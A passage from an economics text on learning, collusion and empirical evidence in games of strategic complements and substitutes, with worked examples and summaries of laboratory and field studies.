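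In the first, there is a smooth function P whose slope in each player's action always has the same sign as that player's marginal return. Bervoets and colleagues call these locally ordinal potential games, and their 2018 working paper lists public goods as an example. Suppose each person wants access to 3 units in total and neighbours value each other's contributions equally, so that δ_ij = δ_ji. We can then use

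P = Σ(3x_i − x_i²/2) − Σ_{i<j} δ_ij·x_i·x_j.

Its slope in x_i is 3 minus the amount available to player i, which is positive exactly when player i wants more.

If the resting points in such a game are isolated from one another, bounded play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. If the network is also not bipartite, that equilibrium is stable. For the four farms in a square, where a neighbour's test plot is worth 0.8 of one's own, the resting points are isolated but the network is bipartite. The farmers therefore reach one of their three equilibria, but the theorem does not rule out the unstable one in which all four test 1.15 plots.

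If the resting points are not isolated, as in the example of the two neighbours and their flood wall, play approaches the set of resting points but may not settle at an equilibrium.

Bervoets and colleagues also show that the equilibria, or connected sets of equilibria, that attract all nearby play are exactly the local maxima of P. In the network with one central farmer and three outer ones, P is 13.5 when the outer farmers do the testing and 4.5 when the central farmer does. Only the first equilibrium is a local maximum, so only it attracts all nearby play, even though its combined payoff is lower. In the second equilibrium, if the central farmer cut her 3 plots by 0.1, each outer farmer would want to test 0.1, giving her access to 0.3 more plots and a reason to cut back further.

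The second class consists of concave games that meet a condition introduced by J. B. Rosen in 1965. For some positive weights r_i and any two different combinations of actions x and y, the condition requires

Σ r_i·(y_i − x_i)·(∂u_i/∂x_i at x − ∂u_i/∂x_i at y) > 0.

In other words, when play moves from x to y, marginal returns must, on a weighted average, fall for players who do more and rise for players who do less. Such a game has at most one equilibrium, and if it has one, the process converges to it with probability 1. In *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) study another payoff-based rule for such games. Bervoets and colleagues report that it also converges to the unique equilibrium.

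With equal weights, the linear game meets Rosen's condition when ρ is between −1 and 1/(n − 1), the same range in which gradual adjustment converges. Three mines that know only their own profits can therefore find the equilibrium, even though three fully informed mines may not if they choose best replies simultaneously.

Under another rule, one player at a time tries a random action and keeps it if it gives a higher payoff. Bervoets and colleagues report that Martin Dindos and Claudio Mezzetti proved that this rule converges in aggregative games where actions are either complements or substitutes around the equilibrium.

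### Reinforcement learning

Players with only a few actions cannot make small adjustments, but they can repeat actions that have given high payoffs. Brian Arthur proposed a rule in which each player has an urn containing balls for each action. The player draws a ball, takes the corresponding action, puts the ball back and adds a number of balls of the same kind equal to the payoff. The player then rescales the contents, keeping the proportions the same, so that the urn holds C·n balls in round n.

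This rule can fail even when the right choice is obvious. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) considers two players who each get 2 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the opponent does. Suppose C is 1/2 and each urn starts with equal shares of both kinds. If a player keeps drawing the worse action, the share of the better one falls from 1/2 to 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. It falls so quickly that the player has about a 30 per cent chance of never trying the better action.

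Posch proved in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (1997) that Arthur's rule can reach such outcomes. Bervoets and colleagues cite this result to show that learning can fail even in a supermodular game where each player has a dominant action. But whether it fails depends on how fast the urn grows. Hopkins and Posch explain that this failure cannot happen in a two-player game with two actions each if C is larger than every payoff. They also prove that it never happens under Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's rule, in which players add balls the same way but do not rescale.

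If the only equilibrium is mixed, as in the game between the factory and the inspector, play under Arthur's rule can cycle around it forever. According to *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* (Posch, 1994), the cycles grow exponentially longer because each new payoff changes the proportions in the urn by less.

### Trial and error that leads to collusion

A small change in how firms experiment can lead them away from the Cournot equilibrium. *Through Trial and Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studies firms that raise or lower output by a small step each period. A firm continues in the same direction if its profit rose and reverses if its profit fell. The firms end up maximising joint profit, even though none of them observes its rivals or knows its own payoff function.

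Suppose the two mines dig 4 units each and both start cutting output in steps of 0.1. The first cut raises each mine's profit from 16 to 16.38, so both continue. If mine 1 had made the cut alone, its profit would have fallen to 15.99. The mines keep cutting until they reach 3 units each and earn 18 each. One more cut lowers each mine's profit to 17.98, so both start raising output again, and they then stay close to 3 units.

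Firms that start at different outputs tend to converge. When both cut output, the smaller firm gains less from the higher price, so its profit is usually the first to fall. It then starts to raise output while the larger firm is still cutting, which narrows the gap between their outputs.

*Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, a 2000 working paper by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, gives a proof for two firms that occasionally move at random. In simulations with these random moves and up to ten identical firms, play always ended near the joint maximum. Without the random moves, about 3 per cent of simulations with three firms and 20 per cent with ten got stuck in cycles away from the joint maximum.

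Bervoets and colleagues' rule avoids collusion because its coin tosses are independent. When the mines produce 3 units each, they change output in opposite directions half the time, and each then finds that digging more would raise its profit. Under Huck and colleagues' rule, each firm's direction depends on its past profits, so the firms' moves become correlated. Each firm then attributes a change in profit to its own move, even though its rival helped cause it.

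What algorithms learn can also depend on what they observe. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) studies algorithms that compete repeatedly on quantity. They can learn the Cournot equilibrium if they respond only to the last period's price. When they respond to richer information, under some conditions they never learn it and may instead converge to a collusive equilibrium.

### Choosing how fast an algorithm learns

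So far the learning rule has been fixed, but a firm that uses a pricing algorithm can choose the algorithm's settings. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, October 2026) analyses two firms that each choose how fast their algorithm learns. Each algorithm sets a high or a low price and adjusts the probability of the high price in proportion to its marginal return. The low price is dominant, so both algorithms eventually charge it, but the firms care about their discounted profits along the way.

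| Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's price is high | Firm 2's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price is high | 8 | −3 |
| Firm 1's price is low | 9 | −1 |
| Gain from the low price | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the low price is more attractive when the rival has also cut its price, so the prices are strategic complements. If firm 1's algorithm learns faster, it reaches the more profitable low price sooner. But this also strengthens firm 2's incentive to cut, so firm 2's price falls faster too, which hurts firm 1.

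Suppose both algorithms start with a 90 per cent probability of the high price, the discount rate is 1 and firm 2's learning rate is 1. Firm 1's best learning rate is then about 0.91. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms choose about 0.48. More patient firms choose slower algorithms. For example, halving the discount rate would halve the equilibrium learning rate.

If undercutting a high-price rival earned 11 instead of 9, the gain from the low price would be 3 against a high price and 2 against a low one, and the prices would be strategic substitutes. Faster learning by firm 1 would then slow the other algorithm down, which would also benefit firm 1. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under substitutes each firm always wants a higher learning rate. No equilibrium exists unless there is a maximum rate, in which case both firms choose it.

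These results resemble the investment strategies of Fudenberg and Tirole. A fast algorithm makes a firm tough, so a firm should invest in speed under strategic substitutes (the "top dog" strategy) but may hold back under complements (the "puppy dog" strategy). Complementarity alone is not enough to make slow learning an equilibrium, but Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for some starting prices if a low-price firm's loss when its rival also cuts its price is large enough relative to the gain from matching a low price.

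Weaker complementarity can raise or lower the equilibrium learning rate. If a low-price firm loses a lot when its rival cuts its price, the firms learn slowly mainly to avoid speeding up each other's learning, so weaker complementarity lets them learn faster. If it loses less, they learn slowly mainly to prolong the period of high prices. With weaker complementarity, high prices do less to slow the rival's learning, so the firms choose even slower algorithms.

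Both prices reach the competitive level in finite time, whatever rates the firms choose. A regulator who checked only the algorithms' final prices would therefore miss the extra profits the firms earn before prices reach that level.

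## Evidence from laboratories and markets

Some people in a market may work out what the rest are about to do, while others expect next month to be like the last. The second group's effect on the market depends on how the first group responds to it, and therefore on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

### How a few naive players affect the rest

John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman developed this idea in a series of papers from 1985 onwards. Suppose many shops have charged the same price for years, and a fall in costs then lowers the equilibrium price by 10. A quarter of the shops are naive and keep charging the old price. The others predict the average price correctly and choose their best replies to it. Let d be the gap between the average price and the new equilibrium, and let s be the slope of a shop's best reply to the average. A careful shop then charges s·d above the new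 equilibrium, so

d = ¼ × 10 + ¾ × s·d, and therefore d = 2.5/(1 − ¾s).

| Slope of the best reply | Careful shops' price, relative to equilibrium | Average price, relative to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (complements) | +5 | +6.25 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 0 | +2.5 |
| −0.8 (substitutes) | −1.25 | +1.56 |

Under complements, the careful shops follow the naive ones part of the way, so when a quarter of the shops are naive, the average price stays more than halfway to its old level. Under substitutes, the careful shops offset some of the mistake. Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr used the same reasoning in 2006 to explain when a minority of irrational people can sway a whole group.

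### Prices after a monetary shock

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007; published in *Econometrica* in 2008) tested this prediction with 76 students in Zurich, who set prices in groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, students chose a price, a whole number from 1 to 30, and forecast the average price of the other three. After 15 periods, the experimenters halved the money supply, which halved the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Everyone received new payoff tables before choosing again, and changing a price cost nothing.

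Fehr and Tyran compared ten groups in which the best reply rose with the others' average price with nine in which it fell at the same rate, and kept almost everything else equal. Both versions had the same single equilibrium with the same payoffs, and departures from the best reply or forecasting errors of a given size reduced payoffs equally in each. They had first tried ordinary price competition, but participants in the pilot sessions tried to collude, which also slowed the adjustment. In the final design, nobody could earn more than in equilibrium without someone else earning less, so collusion had no appeal.

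| After the shock | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | +6.6 | −1.17 |
| Average forecast in the first period, relative to equilibrium | +8.0 | +0.9 |
| Exact equilibrium choices in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods with prices significantly different from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

Participants in both versions chose prices close to the best replies to their own forecasts. The slow adjustment under complements therefore came from the forecasts.

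Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory explains part of the difference. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups in which naive players expect last period's average price to continue and rational players correctly predict what the naive ones will do. A group of four naive players takes 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium under either version. Replacing one of them with a rational player shortens this to 11 periods under complements and 3 under substitutes.

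However, no single mix of players fits both sets of results. The substitutes groups behaved as if one in four members was naive, while the complements groups behaved as if every member was naive after the first period. Whether actions were complements or substitutes therefore seems to have changed both how people formed their forecasts and how much the naive forecasts mattered.

Fehr and Tyran suggest that naive forecasts are easier to recognise as mistakes under substitutes. Suppose every shop in the example expects the old price, which is 10 above the new equilibrium, and chooses a best reply to it. With a slope of 0.8, they all charge 8 above the equilibrium, so their forecasts are wrong by only 2. With a slope of −0.8, they all charge 8 below it, so their forecasts are wrong by 18. An error of a given size cost the same in both versions of the experiment, but naive forecasting produced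 much larger errors under substitutes. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment did not test it separately.

Some of the delay arose because the main payoff tables gave nominal payoffs, which participants had to divide by the others' average price to find their real earnings. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables of real payoffs, prices under complements differed significantly from equilibrium for four periods instead of eight. Under substitutes, prices adjusted at once with either kind of table.

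### Forecasting a price

Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra found a similar contrast in 2009, in an experiment where people only made forecasts. Groups of six forecast a price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. A computer set the price from their average forecast, apart from a small random disturbance. With positive feedback the rule was

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

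and with negative feedback the plus sign before the fraction became a minus. Positive feedback resembles a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy and so push the price up. Negative feedback resembles a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and so push it down. Since each person wants to match the price, forecasts are strategic complements with positive feedback and strategic substitutes with negative feedback.

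If everyone forecast the last price, the price's distance from 60 would shrink by about 5 per cent a period under either rule. In the experiment, prices with negative feedback settled near 60 much faster than that. With positive feedback, participants' forecasts soon agreed closely, but the price typically swung slowly around 60.

The size of the errors may again explain the difference. If all six people forecast 70, the price is about 69.5 with positive feedback, so everybody is nearly right and has little reason to reconsider. With negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so every forecast is too high by about 19.5.

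### Do supermodular games converge better?

These results are consistent with the theorem that adaptive play in a supermodular game with one equilibrium always converges to it. The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and prices in Fehr and Tyran's complements groups did eventually reach equilibrium. In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, Chen and Gazzale (2004) looked at whether people come closer to equilibrium as a game becomes supermodular.

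In their game, player 1 runs a business whose output harms player 2. Player 1 announces a subsidy p_1 per unit of output, to be paid to player 2, and player 2 announces a tax p_2 per unit, to be paid by player 1. Player 1 then chooses an output x. The payoffs are

u_1 = 24x − x²/80 − p_2·x − α(p_1 − p_2)²,

u_2 = p_1·x − x²/40 − β(p_1 − p_2)²,

where α and β are penalties for announcing different prices. In equilibrium both announce 16, whatever the penalties are. If player 1 chooses the most profitable output, x = 40(24 − p_2), player 1's cross-partial between the two prices is 2α and player 2's is 2β − 40. The game is therefore supermodular if β is at least 20. Below that, it is a mixed game, because only player 2's cross-partial is negative.

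Chen and Gazzale ran 27 sessions with 12 students each, 324 in all. Each student played 60 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The table shows the last 20 rounds of the sessions where α was 20. The slope of player 2's best reply, (β − 20)/(β + 40), follows from the payoffs.

| Penalty β | Slope of player 2's best reply | Player 1 announced 16 | Player 2 announced 16 | Player 2 announced 15, 16 or 17 |
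|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 30.2% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 13.3% | 19.8% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 57.8% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 21.7% | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased equilibrium play. Raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference. We would expect this from the slopes, since player 2's response to player 1 is almost the same at 18 as at 20, and nothing abrupt happens when the cross-partial changes sign. However, player 2 reached the equilibrium price somewhat sooner in the supermodular versions than at 18. When Chen and Gazzale simulated longer play, most of their results persisted.

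Complementarity may not fully explain the improvement. Raising β from 0 to 20 also makes any given departure from player 2's best reply 50 per cent more costly, so people may have taken more care. Chen and Gazzale checked for such an effect by raising player 1's penalty α from 10 to 20, which had only weak and inconsistent effects on equilibrium play. But they did not vary the cost of player 2's errors separately from player 2's cross-partial.

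The poor results at a β of 0 are still informative, because simple best-reply dynamics would converge there too. Player 1's best reply is to match player 2's price, so two rounds of simultaneous best replies would multiply any deviation from equilibrium by −1/2. The students were much further from equilibrium than these dynamics would predict.

Chen and Gazzale also describe a 1998 experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker in which pairs of students played Cournot games. When the game had only one equilibrium, which was stable, the students were playing it after a few periods. Other pairs played a game with an unstable equilibrium in the interior and two more at the edges of the range, and they did not learn to play any of the three. Both games are supermodular if we reverse the order of one player's outputs, so the different results show how much the theorem's prediction depends on there being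 only one equilibrium.

### Cooperation

Fehr and Tyran designed their experiment to remove any reason to collude, but firms in many markets have one. Experimental economists had noticed that participants collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, asked whether the difference between strategic complements and strategic substitutes could explain this.

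They put 110 students into fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds. Each player chose a number from 0 to 28 without being told that it stood for a price or a quantity. Six features were the same under complements and substitutes:

- the equilibrium choice of 14;
- the equilibrium payoff of 27.71;
- the choice that maximised the pair's joint payoff, for a given sign of the spillovers;
- the payoff of 41.94 that each player earned if both made that choice;
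- the payoff of 60.14 from a best reply to a fully cooperative partner;
- the steepness of the best reply, with a slope of 0.3 or −0.3.

Price and quantity competition also differ in their spillovers, because a higher price helps a rival while a higher output hurts it. Potters and Suetens therefore ran each version with positive and with negative spillovers. The joint payoff was highest at a choice of 25.5 with positive spillovers and at a choice of 2.5 with negative ones.

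On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the joint maximum, cooperation averaged 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. The sign of the spillovers made no significant difference in either case.

Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory predicts such a gap if some players try to cooperate and others choose best replies. With positive spillovers, the best reply to a cooperative choice of 25.5 is 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes. The pair's average choice is then 21.5 under complements and 18.1 under substitutes, giving cooperation scores of 0.65 and 0.35. The best-replying player is not trying to cooperate in either case, so part of the measured difference reflects self-interest rather than goodwill.

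The pairs that never settled at the joint maximum account for most of the gap. They averaged 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes, the latter being slightly more competitive than the equilibrium. Eleven pairs under each version reached stable full cooperation, but this took an average of 7 rounds under complements and 14 under substitutes.

Players also tended to follow their partners' changes in both the complements and substitutes versions, even though best replies under substitutes move the opposite way. Potters and Suetens attribute this to players who reward cooperation and punish its absence. Such behaviour makes actions complementary in practice even when the payoffs make them substitutes, so an experimenter who sets the payoffs does not fully control whether players respond in the same direction or the opposite one.

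### Repeated games without a known end

The result changes if players do not know which round will be the last. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the same payoffs with positive spillovers. Each of their 160 students played at least 20 repeated games, with a newly drawn partner in each game. After every round, each game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing.

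The average choice did not differ significantly between complements (18.7) and substitutes (19.1). But full cooperation was more common under substitutes. In the last ten of the 20 games analysed, about 40 per cent of choices under substitutes were at or very near the joint maximum, compared with about 25 per cent under complements. The remaining choices tended to be more cooperative under complements, although this difference was not significant.

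Mermer and colleagues argue that full cooperation is riskier under complements. A player who cooperates fully by choosing 25.5, while the partner plays a best reply, earns 5.89 under complements and 10.71 under substitutes. Potters and Suetens had noted that such a difference is unavoidable if their six features are kept equal. The usual theory of repeated games does not include this payoff. It implies that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in either version if the chance of another round is at least 56 per cent. If the game is simplified to two actions, a stricter criterion that accounts for the risk puts the threshold at 87 per cent under complements and 52 per cent under substitutes.

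The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), emphasizes timing more. In the first rounds, when players knew nothing about their new partners, they cooperated more under substitutes than under complements. This difference then faded because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative move.

Cooperation also depends on how easily players can change their plans. *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* (Embrey, Mengel and Peeters, 2018) reports an experiment in which 288 students each programmed a response to each of a partner's four possible actions. Players could always override their program for one round at a small cost. When they could not rewrite it during a game, they cooperated more under substitutes than under complements. When each player could rewrite it alone, also at a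 small cost, cooperation rose under complements but not under substitutes, and became higher under complements.

Embrey and colleagues suggest that fear of miscoordination explains the pattern. In their games, a cooperator whose partner plays a best reply to cooperation is equally badly off under complements and substitutes. But if the partner plays the equilibrium action, the cooperator earns 14 under complements and 25 under substitutes. A player who can change plans can limit how long such a loss lasts.

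Knowing whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes is not enough to predict which markets will be more collusive. Complements make partial cooperation spread more easily, but they can also make it more dangerous to be the first to cooperate fully.

### Why actions can move together

In a laboratory the experimenter chooses the payoffs. Outside it, economists usually see only what people or firms did, and have to infer from that whether their actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Checking whether the actions rise and fall together can give the wrong answer.

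The two mines' outputs are strategic substitutes, yet both rise when demand grows. Suppose demand and the mines' unit costs vary from year to year, independently of one another. Let A be the price at which demand falls to zero, and let c_1 and c_2 be the unit costs. Mine 1's equilibrium output is (A + c_2 − 2c_1)/3, and mine 2's is the same with the costs swapped. If both costs have the same variance, the covariance between the two outputs is

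(variance of A − 4 × variance of each cost)/9.

The outputs therefore move together whenever the variance of demand is more than four times that of costs. An economist who looked only at output would then mistake the mines' outputs for strategic complements. Similarly, if two bakeries in distant towns buy flour from the same mill, their prices will rise together even though neither responds to the other's price.

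People also choose whom they associate with. If two friends both take out a small loan, one may have encouraged the other, or they may have become friends because both run market stalls and need credit. Likewise, firms in the same district may have settled there because they had similar plans.

A change that affects only one player avoids the first problem. When only mine 1 got cheaper machines, it expanded by 2 units and mine 2 contracted by 1. Dividing the second change by the first gives −1/2, which is the slope of mine 2's best reply. The method works only if mine 1's cost is connected with mine 2's output solely through mine 1's output. It would fail for a rise in the price of fuel if both mines bought from the same supplier, because mine 2's costs would rise too.

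### Tests that use equilibrium play

Sometimes no such isolated change is available. In 2012 Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang showed that multiple equilibria, which usually make data harder to interpret, can help reveal the sign of the interaction. Their test assumes that each player's private information is independent of the others' once we hold observed conditions fixed.

Suppose we observe many similar towns, each with two cafés that decide whether to open on Sunday. Each café's staff costs are private and independent of the other's. If the cafés in every town play the same equilibrium, their two decisions are statistically independent, whether they are complements or substitutes. Now suppose the cafés play one equilibrium in half the towns and another in the rest. Under complements, both cafés might open with probability 80 per cent in the first half and 20 per cent in the second. Under substitutes,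 one café might open with probability 80 per cent and the other with probability 20 per cent in the first half, with the roles reversed in the second.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each café opens, across all towns | 50% | 50% |
| Both cafés open, across all towns | 34% | 16% |
| Both would open if the decisions were independent | 25% | 25% |

If the cafés open together more often than they would if their decisions were independent, that is evidence of complements, and if they do so less often, it is evidence of substitutes. If the decisions are uncorrelated, we cannot tell from this comparison which they are. The comparison would also be misleading if the towns differed in ways we could not see, such as the number of Sunday tourists, because the cafés would then open together more often even if neither affected the other.

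Andrés Aradillas-López and Amit Gandhi (2016) allow more than two ordered actions, such as the number of branches a chain opens in a town. As Vives and Vravosinos explain, equilibrium play restricts the covariance between a player's action and a "strategic index", which captures how the others' actions affect that player's incentives. The restriction holds even if players in different markets play different equilibria, so an economist can use it without knowing how players select an equilibrium.

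Natalia Lazzati and colleagues (2023) instead test whether the data could have come from pure equilibrium play in which best replies always rise, or always fall. If a single firm has fixed payoffs and no ties among its best replies, one price cut in response to a rival's price rise, like the barber's, rules out a best reply that always rises. According to Vives and Vravosinos, the method can also recover how a player ranks its actions, given the conditions and the other players' actions.

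### Estimates from finance and villages

Several finance studies look for situations in which complementarity should be stronger for some players than for others. Investors who leave a mutual fund impose trading costs on those who stay, and these costs are higher if the fund holds assets that are hard to sell. In a 2010 study that Vives and Vravosinos cite, Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang used this difference in costs to identify complementarity. They found that poor performance led to larger withdrawals from funds with illiquid assets than from other funds. Bad news about a fund gives its investors a common reason to leave, but it does not by itself explain why they react more strongly when the fund's assets are illiquid.

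Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2011) studied an expansion of Argentina's public credit registry that let lenders see other banks' assessments of more borrowers. Banks that already had a poor opinion of a firm learned nothing new about it from the change, but they knew that other banks would now see that opinion. They reduced their lending to the firm, probably because they expected other banks to lend less too.

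Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, estimated how households' decisions to take up microfinance in 43 Indian villages depended on their neighbours' expected decisions, and found strategic complementarity in 16 of the villages. The same decision can therefore have different strategic effects in different places, although some of the variation may come from estimating each village separately. The model also treats the social network as given, so it does not rule out that households with similar needs formed links with each other.

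### Belgian manufacturers

The most direct field evidence on prices comes from a study of Belgian manufacturing by Mary Amiti, Oleg Itskhoki and Jozef Konings (2019). They measured how firms' prices responded to competitors' prices while holding the firms' own costs fixed, and used changes in competitors' costs to separate this response from the effects of conditions that all the firms faced. A typical firm raised its price by about 0.4 per cent when its competitors raised theirs by 1 per cent.

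Firms differ widely around this average. Vives and Vravosinos report that small firms showed no strategic complementarity, while large firms showed a lot, with a response of about 0.5 per cent.

In a common model of demand, a firm's size could matter because its elasticity of demand depends on its market share. Suppose the elasticity, e, is 5(1 − m) + m, where m is the firm's market share. It is about 5 for a tiny firm, which can easily lose its customers to others, and falls as the firm's share grows. The most profitable price is the unit cost times e/(e − 1).

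If competitors' price rises increase a large firm's share from 40 to 50 per cent, its elasticity falls from 3.4 to 3, so its best price rises from about 1.42 to 1.5 times its cost. If they increase a tiny firm's share from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, its elasticity hardly changes, so its best price stays at about 1.25 times its cost. Like the bakeries with constant-elasticity demand, the tiny firm sells more when its rivals charge more but has almost no reason to change its own price.
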